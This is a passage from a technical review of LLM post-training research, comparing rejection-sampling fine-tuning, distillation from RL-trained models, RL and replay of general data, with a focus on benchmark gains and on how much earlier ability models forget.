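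This evidence is not conclusive, however. Chaudhry used at most 100 puzzles, while Xiong and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of problems, and repeating a few puzzles for many epochs could itself limit what a model learns. Chaudhry's three-round model also trained for more steps and on more kept answers than the one-round model, and its gain of 3.2 points is not much larger than the variation between machines. A run that generated new samples at every step on the same 100 puzzles would settle the question, but Chaudhry did not have the computing budget for it.

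Chaudhry's result, which looks discouraging for a developer with one fixed batch of samples, may not apply to the R1 recipe, even though that recipe also uses a fixed batch. Chaudhry sampled from the base model and then trained that same model, while DeepSeek sampled from a checkpoint that RL had already made far better than the model it went on to train.

### Samples from a model that has been through RL

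To test how well such samples work on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science, and the other only with SFT on the 800,000 samples from R1's pipeline.

| Test | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's samples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
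| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

SFT scored higher than RL on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. Chaudhry found the reverse, and the source of the samples explains the difference. Here they came from a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with RL, so the experiment compares learning from a much larger model with learning without one. It shows that a model can gain the benefits of RL by training on text from another model, but not that RL was unnecessary, since the larger model needed it to produce the samples.

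It also does not show that the filter mattered much. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on 920 answers from R1, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, without removing the wrong ones. R1 was right 85.4% of the time, so about 134 of the answers were wrong. Their model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for the base model and 50.6% for the best of three published models that other teams had trained from the same base with RL. That is roughly four fifths of the improvement DeepSeek got in reaching 72.6%, with about a thousandth as many samples and no check for correctness. The two teams ran their tests separately, so the fraction is only approximate.

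Hu and colleagues examined what the model could have learned from so few examples. The base model and the RL models mostly solved problems in a fixed series of steps and rarely wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". R1 uses these words often, and so did the model trained on its answers, which repeatedly went back to try another approach. Its solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the base model. When Hu and colleagues blocked these words, the score fell but stayed broadly comparable, so the model had probably learned to reconsider its approach and not just to use the words.

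Filtering the base model's own answers is unlikely to have done this, because the base model almost never worked this way. Another model's answers can supply the missing examples.

In the R1 recipe, the sampler and the model being trained are the same size, so experiments with a larger teacher are an imperfect test of it. *AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, includes a small experiment that avoids this problem. It used a web-research agent with 122 billion parameters, tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find online. In one condition, the developers trained the model directly on a collection of browsing trajectories, which are complete records of searches, pages read and conclusions drawn. In the other, an agent that had already learned to browse worked through the same problems again, and the developers trained a fresh copy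 of the original model on the new trajectories that passed the checks. The fresh copy scored 57.1%, compared with 52.3% for the model trained directly on the original trajectories.

The developers suggest that the regenerated trajectories may have been closer to what the fresh copy would do anyway, more consistent in their search decisions, or cleaner in their reasoning. The experiment could not separate these explanations. It used a simplified version of the agent, and the team left the method out of its final system. *AREX* describes the sampler only as "browse-trained" and does not specify whether that training included RL. Still, the experiment is one of the few tests of restarting from a fresh copy with a proper comparison, which Tencent's restart for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* lacked.

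None of these experiments used the combination that DeepSeek did. A direct test would be to apply RL to a base model, sample answers from the result, train a fresh copy of the base model on the answers that pass the filter, and compare it with the RL checkpoint on the same tests. In Chaudhry's set-up, this would need only one more sampling run, from the finished GRPO model.

### How much the quality of the check matters

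Skipping the check is risky when a model trains on its own answers, despite what Hu and colleagues' result might suggest. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found this for programming-contest problems. They built a set of 26,600 problems with automatically generated tests, including inputs that slow or careless programs are likely to fail on. They then sampled five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B, a finished reasoning model, and picked 4,989 problems for which some answers passed and others failed. From these they made three training sets with one answer per problem. One set used correct answers, one used wrong answers, and one used answers chosen at random.

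They also trained the same model with RL, using either their own tests or those from TACO, an older dataset. The scores cover 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| SFT on random answers | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| SFT on correct answers | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| RL with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
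| RL with the new tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

Correct answers were better training data than wrong or random ones, but all three sets lowered the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The smaller differences are probably noise, because one point is about one of the 105 problems and it makes little sense that random answers would do more harm than wrong ones. The overall decline resembles Qwen3's small drop on LiveCodeBench after its fusion stage, and both may have happened because a finished model has little to learn from answers it could already write. Training on the correct answers did improve results when the model had ten attempts, which suggests that it added or preserved some variety in the model's answers.

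RL also needed good tests. Training with TACO's tests made the model slightly worse at solving problems in one attempt, while training with the better tests made it slightly better.

He and colleagues also measured what share of the programs that passed each set of tests were wrong, using verdicts from the contest sites or their official tests. Among programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed TACO's tests, 82% were wrong on the hardest problems. With the new tests, the figure was 44% on the hardest problems and 5% on the easiest. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the share on the hardest problems was 37% with TACO's tests and 18% with the new ones. Bayes' rule predicts this difference between the two models, which is a practical reason to sample from a model after RL, because the same tests then yield cleaner data.

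### Using failed attempts

A pass-or-fail check discards a lot of useful work on long tasks, because an agent fixing a bug may take dozens of sensible steps and then fail because of one bad edit. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the good steps from failed attempts. Their data were a stronger teacher model's trajectories on software-repair tasks, and 61% of these trajectories had failed. They sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories and used Claude 4 Sonnet to label every step of the failed ones as good, unnecessary or harmful. When they trained the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, they kept the harmful steps in its context but excluded them from the loss, so it could learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

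| Training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Both, unmasked | 28.5% |
| Both, with harmful steps in the failures masked | 32.2% |

Masking the harmful steps added 1.3 points to ordinary rejection sampling, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The gain is modest, and training runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by about 1.1 points. In a separate check with several training runs on failures alone, masking added 1.1 points. Claude's labels were also rough. It caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a set of 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, so a better critic might produce a larger gain.

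Training only on failures gave about nine tenths of the improvement that training on successes did (second row of the table). When the teacher is much stronger than the student, most of the benefit comes from imitating how the teacher works, and keeping only its successful attempts adds a little more. Hu and colleagues' results with unfiltered answers from R1 fit the same pattern.

Slinko and colleagues did not compare their method with RL, which can also learn from the harmful steps. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO still led by 7.7 points after three rounds of resampling. Chaudhry says possible reasons include learning from failures, fresher samples and a higher learning rate, but did not separate their effects.

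### Tests outside the training task

Most of these experiments tested models only on the skills they were trained on. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested models on mathematics, and He and colleagues did the same with programming. The *AREX* comparison has a single score, on BrowseComp. Slinko and colleagues tested only software repair and left generalisation to future work. Guo and colleagues tested mathematics, science and code, all of which were in the training data.

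Chaudhry tested whether training on counting puzzles transferred to 500 of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. The base model scored 88.0%, the models after one round of fine-tuning between 90.9% and 91.9%, and the GRPO models between 92.7% and 93.3%. The control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer reached 93.2%, so the whole improvement may come from presenting the answer properly rather than from practice on the puzzles.

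Hu and colleagues provide the strongest sign of transfer. Their model was trained only on mathematics problems, but its score on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond rose from 34.9% to 60.0%. The three RL models scored between 48.4% and 57.7%. One of them scored 68.0% on MATH-500, a test of ordinary mathematics problems, below the base model's 70.1%. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because its RL training accepted only whole numbers as answers. They also report that their model did well in other domains, while some of the RL models seemed more prone to overfitting.

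Of these teams, only Hu and colleagues also reported a test of ordinary requests, such as writing a letter, following a set format or recalling a fact. RL beat a single round of filtering and roughly matched constant resampling in mathematics and puzzles. A method that teaches a model a task less well might disrupt its other abilities either less or more.

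## Experiments on whether supervised fine-tuning forgets more

Several recent papers argue that SFT makes models forget because it trains them on answers written by people or other models, which they would seldom have produced themselves. In RL, on this account, the model learns only from its own answers, so its behaviour changes less and it keeps more of its earlier abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) instead attributes much of the reported forgetting to the choice of learning rate and batch size.

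Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. It is SFT, but on answers generated by the model being trained or a closely related model.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argued in *RL's Razor* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, using either GRPO or SFT on the same prompts. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. Because the results depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. RL improved the new skill with little change in the benchmark scores, whereas SFT lowered those scores as it improved the new skill. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with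 a large drop.

The sharpest forgetting in the paper came from training on the mathematics examples, which were rejection samples from DeepSeek-R1, an RL-trained model. But R1 is more than 200 times larger than the model trained on its answers, and its long reasoning looks very different from an ordinary chat model's answers.

The researchers looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best predictor was KL(original ‖ tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. To test it over many runs, they used a tiny image network trained to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and counted any even label as correct for an even digit, so that very different sets of answers could all be fully correct. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing pictures, while measures of how far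 the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

The researchers also tested SFT with better targets on the image network. For each image, they calculated which fully correct distribution of labels was closest to the original network's. SFT on labels drawn from that distribution forgot less than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network on both the old and the new task. RL protected against forgetting here only by leading the network to a solution close to the original. This is encouraging for rejection sampling from an RL checkpoint, though a three-layer network choosing among ten labels is much simpler than a language model.

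One method tested on the chemistry questions was a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that trained the language model only on its own correct answers and sampled new ones throughout training. The model learned and forgot roughly as much as it did with GRPO. Another method, which used both right and wrong answers from other models, gave results similar to ordinary SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't seem to be what protects a model from forgetting in RL.

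### A fixed batch of the model's own answers

Developers who use rejection sampling usually draw the answers once and train on them for several epochs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on chat models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics test and two safety tests.

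They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. The first used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. The second, which they call Self-SFT, sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model and then trained it on all the correct ones for two epochs. The table gives the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models, so a negative number is an improvement.

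| Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, own correct answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, larger model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, larger model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training each model on its own filtered answers helped on IFEval, but after MMLU training both models had forgotten more than they did with the larger model's answers. This is hard to explain with the KL account, because a model's own correct answers are the closest fully correct target it can have. The measured distances don't explain it either. On MMLU, the Qwen model moved only a third as far with its own answers as with the larger model's (a KL divergence of 3.0 compared with 9.2) but still forgot more. Across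 all the runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation.

One possible reason is that two epochs of large updates on a fixed batch can move the model well past the distribution the batch came from, even when that distribution is close to the model's own at the start. The small models were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT forgot less at 10⁻⁵ but did not learn the new task as well, even after ten epochs.

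Drawing new answers from the model at the start of each epoch worked much better. In tests with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this version of SFT matched or beat SFT on the larger model's answers in accuracy on the target task, with mild forgetting or none. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates learned less than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases. The researchers concluded that training on fresh answers from the model itself is the main protection against forgetting.

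Ordinary SFT also hurt performance on open-ended requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval. After SFT on the larger model's answers, the rate was 23.5% with IFEval as the training task, 11.6% with MMLU and zero with Countdown. After GRPO, it was between 41.2% and 43.1%. The zero may have resulted more from the examples than from SFT in general. Joshi and colleagues point out that the released Countdown answers contain no written reasoning, so the model may have learned to reply to everything with a bare equation.

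Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why SFT doesn't forget less than RL, even though it minimises forward KL. One bell curve represented old knowledge and another the new task. When the model had only one curve to move, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old knowledge than reverse KL, which represented RL. When the model had a separate curve for the new task, reverse KL moved that curve and left the old one largely unchanged, while forward KL reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.12. But when the new task was far enough from the old knowledge, the simulated RL also started to forget.

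*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling reasoning as paths through a graph. It proves that continued SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero if they conflict with the new task. The proof applies to training that continues indefinitely, so a short, gentle run may still do little harm.

### Tokens that contradict the model

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trace the forgetting to particular tokens in the training answers. For each token, they measure the probability the model assigns to it and the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. They call a token a "confident conflict" when both are low, which means the model puts most of its probability on a different token. Confident conflicts produce large gradients because the loss rises steeply as a token's probability approaches zero.

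In a pilot experiment, the researchers ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% on both measures. This nearly eliminated the forgetting on their benchmarks. Their full method, EAFT, reduces the weight of such tokens instead of dropping them. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by that entropy's maximum, ln 20 (about 3.0).

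Suppose a model gives 98% to one token and 0.5% to each of four others, and the training answer contains one of the four. The ordinary loss on that token is 5.3, but the entropy is only about 0.13, so EAFT gives the token 4% of its usual weight. If the model had spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the weight would be 100%.

The training data were 19,000 correct answers that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to mathematics and reasoning problems. The general score is the average score on MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun reference.

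| Model | General: untrained | General: SFT | General: EAFT | Maths: SFT | Maths: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 66.5 | 65.5 |

In two of the three models, EAFT kept most of the general ability that SFT lost, but scored up to one point lower in mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model's loss under SFT came largely from the pronoun test, where its score fell by 10.7 points. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points and its IFEval score by 1.5.

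Masking can also hurt the skill being trained. A broader mask, which removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy whatever their probability, lowered the same model's mathematics average to 65.6%, below the 68.3% it scored before fine-tuning. A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so low forgetting is only impressive when the new skill improves. Diao and colleagues warn that EAFT will also protect mistakes the model makes confidently.

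Confident conflicts can't be the whole explanation. A model rarely samples a token to which it assigns a probability of half a percent, so its own answers should contain few such conflicts, at least before training changes the model. Yet the small Llama model in Chen and colleagues' experiment lost 34.6 points from training on its own answers.

### Bringing outside examples closer to the model

If distance is the problem, a developer can try to turn someone else's answers into ones the model would plausibly have written. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the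 teacher's.

SDFT relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a set of tool-use requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time on its own and every time when given the expert's answer. With the answer in its prompt, the model also stayed fairly close to its usual behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the expert answers. When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under SDFT, but under SFT it lost each skill once training on the next began.

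Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, left SFT as it was and changed the data. Their method, projection sampling, turns an expert answer into a version that the model itself finds more probable:

1. The model reads the question and the expert answer, and starts its own version with a block of 32 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the draft, and the model rewrites everything after it, still with the expert answer in view.
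3. The program accepts the new draft with probability min(1, [p(new)/p(old)] × [κ(old)/κ(new)]). Here p is the probability that the model gives a draft without seeing the expert answer, and κ is the probability of proposing it with the answer in view.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block.

With enough steps and only correct drafts, this would sample from π₊, the distribution that rejection sampling gives. It can work on problems the model would almost never solve by itself, where ordinary rejection sampling yields nothing to keep. However, by the paper's formula, producing an answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 270,000 tokens.

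The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Earlier" is the average score on five tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. Karan and colleagues report an average of 59.7% for the untrained model, but its five scores average 60.3%, so the table uses 60.3%.

| Training | Chemistry | Earlier, after chemistry | Medicine | Earlier, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
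| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on a simple rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| SFT on projection samples | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

In chemistry, projection sampling gave the best result on the new task and the least forgetting. In medicine, it was hardly better than asking the model to rewrite each expert answer once in its own words, and the model still lost almost nine points on earlier abilities. On hard mathematics problems, SFT on the textbook solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.5% to 24.3%. Training on projection samples instead raised the score to 49.5% and barely changed the model's scores outside mathematics. GRPO reached 45.7% on the same problems.

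The rewritten answers suit only the model that rewrote them. When the researchers trained Qwen on answers they had adapted to Olmo, another open model of the same size, Qwen did much worse than with any other method. So an answer written by a language model is not necessarily close to what the model being trained would write.

### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues reran several of these experiments with different settings. Their best-known example uses the tool-use task from the SDFT paper and the same Qwen model. SFT scored 67.35% on the new task with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and 64 examples per update, and 66.32% with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 16 examples per update. That difference of 1.03 points is one question on the 97-question test. The second run averaged 9.27 points higher than the first on six benchmarks of the model's earlier abilities. On IFEval, the model's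 score fell from 73% to 40% in the first run and to 70% in the second.

A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the first run. Joshi and colleagues argue that choosing settings this way gave SFT its reputation for forgetting. They propose choosing the settings that maximise the gain on the new task plus the average change in the model's earlier abilities.

To compare SFT with SDFT on these terms, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and 42 combinations for SDFT, which has an extra setting. They measured retention in nine categories: code, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety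 training) and refusal of harmful requests. The table shows the settings with the best combined score.

| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of earlier ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Neither method has a clear lead on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT is better on both counts. If a developer will accept a loss of at most three points, the difference is larger, with SDFT gaining 18.5 points and SFT gaining 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before earlier abilities collapsed, but it still needed careful tuning and took about 1.9 times the resources to train.

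The researchers then repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the change in earlier abilities.

| Model and new task | SFT, aggressive | SFT, gentle | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
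| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, gentler settings produced a slight gain instead of a 33-point loss, and the model also learned the new task better. It is unclear which learning rate the original experiment used. Chen and colleagues' paper gives 5×10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter models, but their released script uses 5×10⁻⁵. They more likely used the higher rate, because it reproduces the heavy forgetting they reported, while the gentle run on IFEval used the lower rate and caused little forgetting.

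Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate stopped SFT from learning the new task. Batch size may explain the difference from the low-rate runs in the table, which used 16 or 32 examples per update instead of 128 and so made four to eight times as many updates per epoch. Training for longer helped less. In a test on the chemistry task, three epochs at a low rate did not catch up with two epochs at a higher one.

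High learning rates mainly lowered scores on tasks where the model had to write out its answer. At the highest rate, scores on code, mathematics, instruction following and safety fell by 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and method. Multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8 points, so testing a fine-tuned model with MMLU alone would miss most of the damage. The model may have kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to present it in the required form.

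### How much of the claim survives

The reply refutes the claim that SFT on answers the model didn't write has to cause severe forgetting. On-policy training still forgets less over a wider range of settings, and it keeps an advantage when the new task is hard to learn with gentle training. GRPO retained more than well-tuned SFT in both comparisons with the 1-billion-parameter model. The reruns somewhat favour SFT, because the researchers searched for good SFT settings but used only one GRPO recipe in each case.

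*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds because Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best trade-offs over a range of learning rates, including 10⁻⁵. They found the same trade-off on the chemistry task with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is about where to stop on the trade-off curve. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs, going from the best combined score to the best chemistry score gained 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability. *RL's Razor* also describes SFT as deteriorating fastest near its highest accuracy.

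None of the reruns included Self-SFT, so nobody has shown whether gentler settings would also reduce forgetting when a model trains on a fixed batch of its own answers. They probably would, since Chen and colleagues saw less forgetting at a lower learning rate.

### Applying this to R1

DeepSeek retrained V3-Base on answers from Dev2, an RL checkpoint descended from the same base model. If RL keeps a model close to where it started, those answers should be more probable under V3-Base than an unrelated model's would be. This is an inference, as DeepSeek published no measurement of the distance between the two models. The distance may well be sizeable, because Dev2 had been through SFT on edited first-person reasoning before RL, and the RL favoured long solutions of a kind that base models seldom write. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 per token would add up to about 61 over an average mathematics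 sample of 6,094 tokens.

The closest test is a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, who used SFT to train models on answers generated during a GRPO run. These models did slightly worse than the GRPO models on the new task and forgot slightly more. This supports the R1 design, but the answers came from every stage of the RL run, including the beginning, when the model had hardly changed. DeepSeek took its answers from a checkpoint at the end of a much longer process.

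DeepSeek used the same starting learning rate (5×10⁻⁵) and batch size (128) as the run in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 33 points, yet Dev3 scored higher than V3-Base on six of the eight tests that DeepSeek reported for both. A learning rate that suits one model can be wrong for another, and R1's model is more than 80 times larger than the Llama model. DeepSeek's data were also far more varied and included general examples, which may have acted as replay.

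Restarting from a base model may itself have left less to forget. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the fragile abilities were those a chat model uses to write a usable answer, and a base model has learned few of them. Alibaba instead continued from Qwen3's RL checkpoint, which already had strong reasoning that it could lose, and trained it partly on its own filtered answers. This approach is closer to Self-SFT, and the evidence from small models suggests that developers who use it should choose a low learning rate or draw new answers between epochs.

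## Experiments on mixing in general data

Mixing general data into the training set limits forgetting because a lost ability then raises the training loss. A lower learning rate instead limits forgetting by changing the whole model less. General data made up 22% of the samples in DeepSeek's SFT mixture for R1 but only 6% of the tokens. Developers seldom change the share of general data alone, so the best evidence of its effect comes from experiments that vary the mixture.

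### How replay works

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, call the share of fine-tuning steps spent on general data the replay fraction, ρ. Training then minimises, on average,

(1 − ρ) × (loss on new data) + ρ × (loss on general data)

A toy model shows how mixing in general data (replay) differs from other ways to limit forgetting. Suppose the model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. The new task requires a + b = 1, and an old ability stays intact only while b = 0. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally until a = b = ½, which damages the old ability. A lower learning rate follows the same path more slowly, so stopping early does less damage but leaves the task only partly learned. A penalty on distance from the starting weights shrinks a and b equally. Replay pushes only b back toward 0, so training ends at a = 1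 and b = 0, which satisfies both conditions.

The KL penalty in GRPO wouldn't lead to this solution either. It compares the model's answers with a reference copy's on the new task's prompts, where only the sum a + b matters, so it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

A real network may have no solution that serves both purposes, in which case ρ sets the balance between them. Replay also protects only the abilities that its data exercise, so a thousand chat samples may do little to preserve translation ability.

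If the answers in the general data are sampled from the original model, the loss on that data equals KL(original ‖ tuned) on the general prompts plus a constant. The average gradient of this loss is zero at the start and grows as the model drifts from the original, so training on these answers mostly preserves the model's existing abilities. Answers from another source also teach the model something new. For R1, the general data taught more than it preserved, because DeepSeek restarted from a base model that had never learned to chat.

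### Early evidence

OpenAI used replay in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by RL on human preferences. The RL lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI then added to the RL updates a gradient from next-token prediction on pretraining text. This partly reversed the declines, and human raters liked the answers no less. Strengthening the KL penalty instead reduced reward more and never fully restored the reading scores, as expected from the toy model.

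In 2023 Guanting Dong and colleagues, who were not the team behind RAFT, fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on mathematics, code and chat. Mixing the three improved performance over training on a single source when data were scarce, but reduced it somewhat when data were plentiful. The amount of each kind of data mattered more than the ratio between them. Models trained on chat last lost much of their mathematical ability, but including a small fraction of the mathematics and code data in the final chat stage prevented most of that loss.

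### Varying the share of chat data

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, provides the clearest test of how much general data to include. The researchers wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. They started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as a chat model, and fine-tuned it on different mixes of documents and chat data. The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers to prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of chat and instruction data.

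| Training mix | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18% | 85% |
| 100% documents | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |

Making chat data 30% of the mix reduced the loss on IFEval from 40 points to 6, but it also reduced the gain on the documents from 25 points to 18. No mix kept the original IFEval score, including those with more chat data, and even training on chat data alone lowered it.

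That last result seems to conflict with the theory, since training a model on its own samples should not change it on average. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update still changes the weights a little. After the first update, the samples are no longer on-policy, and the errors build up. In a separate run on Qwen3-32B's own answers, every practical learning rate lowered the IFEval score. Replay data can therefore do some damage too, and a developer can't make up for a damaging training run just by adding more of it.

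When only a small LoRA adapter was trained, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. This fits the toy model, where limiting the size of the change does not direct it away from the old ability.

The new data in this experiment were company documents. Long solutions to mathematics problems look more like a chat model's usual output, so they might cause less forgetting, and a smaller share of chat data might be enough to offset it.

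### Three kinds of replay in one model

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a more elaborate mixture. Jupiter-N is a version of Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Drayson wanted to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and skill at using a computer terminal while keeping the model's existing abilities. Three of the nine datasets in the mixture were replay data.

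| Replay data | Samples | Tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's new answers to chat and instruction prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 million | 7% | 2% |
| Nemotron's new reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 million | 2% | 0.5% |
| Instruction data from Nemotron's original post-training | 15,000 | 52.0 million | 13% | 7% |
| All replay | 25,260 | 68.6 million | 22% | 10% |

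General data make up the same share of samples in this mixture as in R1's, but again a much smaller share of tokens. Here the cause is the terminal data, which make up 26% of the samples but 84% of the tokens. However, Drayson trained with a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, while the terminal samples average almost 20,000. If the training code truncated samples at that limit, general data would have supplied around 30% of the tokens the model learned from.

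Jupiter-N kept Nemotron's abilities on the tests that Drayson reports. With reasoning on, IFEval stayed at 90.2%, and GSM8K rose from 93.6% to 94.0%, a difference of six questions. IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 69.7% to 73.8%. Scores on the new skills also rose, from 43.6% to 52.7% on a terminal benchmark and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh version of MMLU with reasoning off. Drayson did not train the large model without replay, and the training was light (one epoch of LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower), which alone might have preserved much of Nemotron's abilities.

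Trial runs on a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters did compare mixtures with and without replay. These are scores with reasoning on:

| Mixture | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data, no replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New data plus the model's own chat answers | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replaying chat answers recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. This would be expected if replay protects only the abilities it covers, but Drayson warns that other training settings also changed between runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In another series of runs, with reasoning off, adding Welsh chat to a mixture that already had replay lowered IFEval from 80.0% to 76.9%. The final mixture therefore included more instruction data.

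### Replay for reasoning itself

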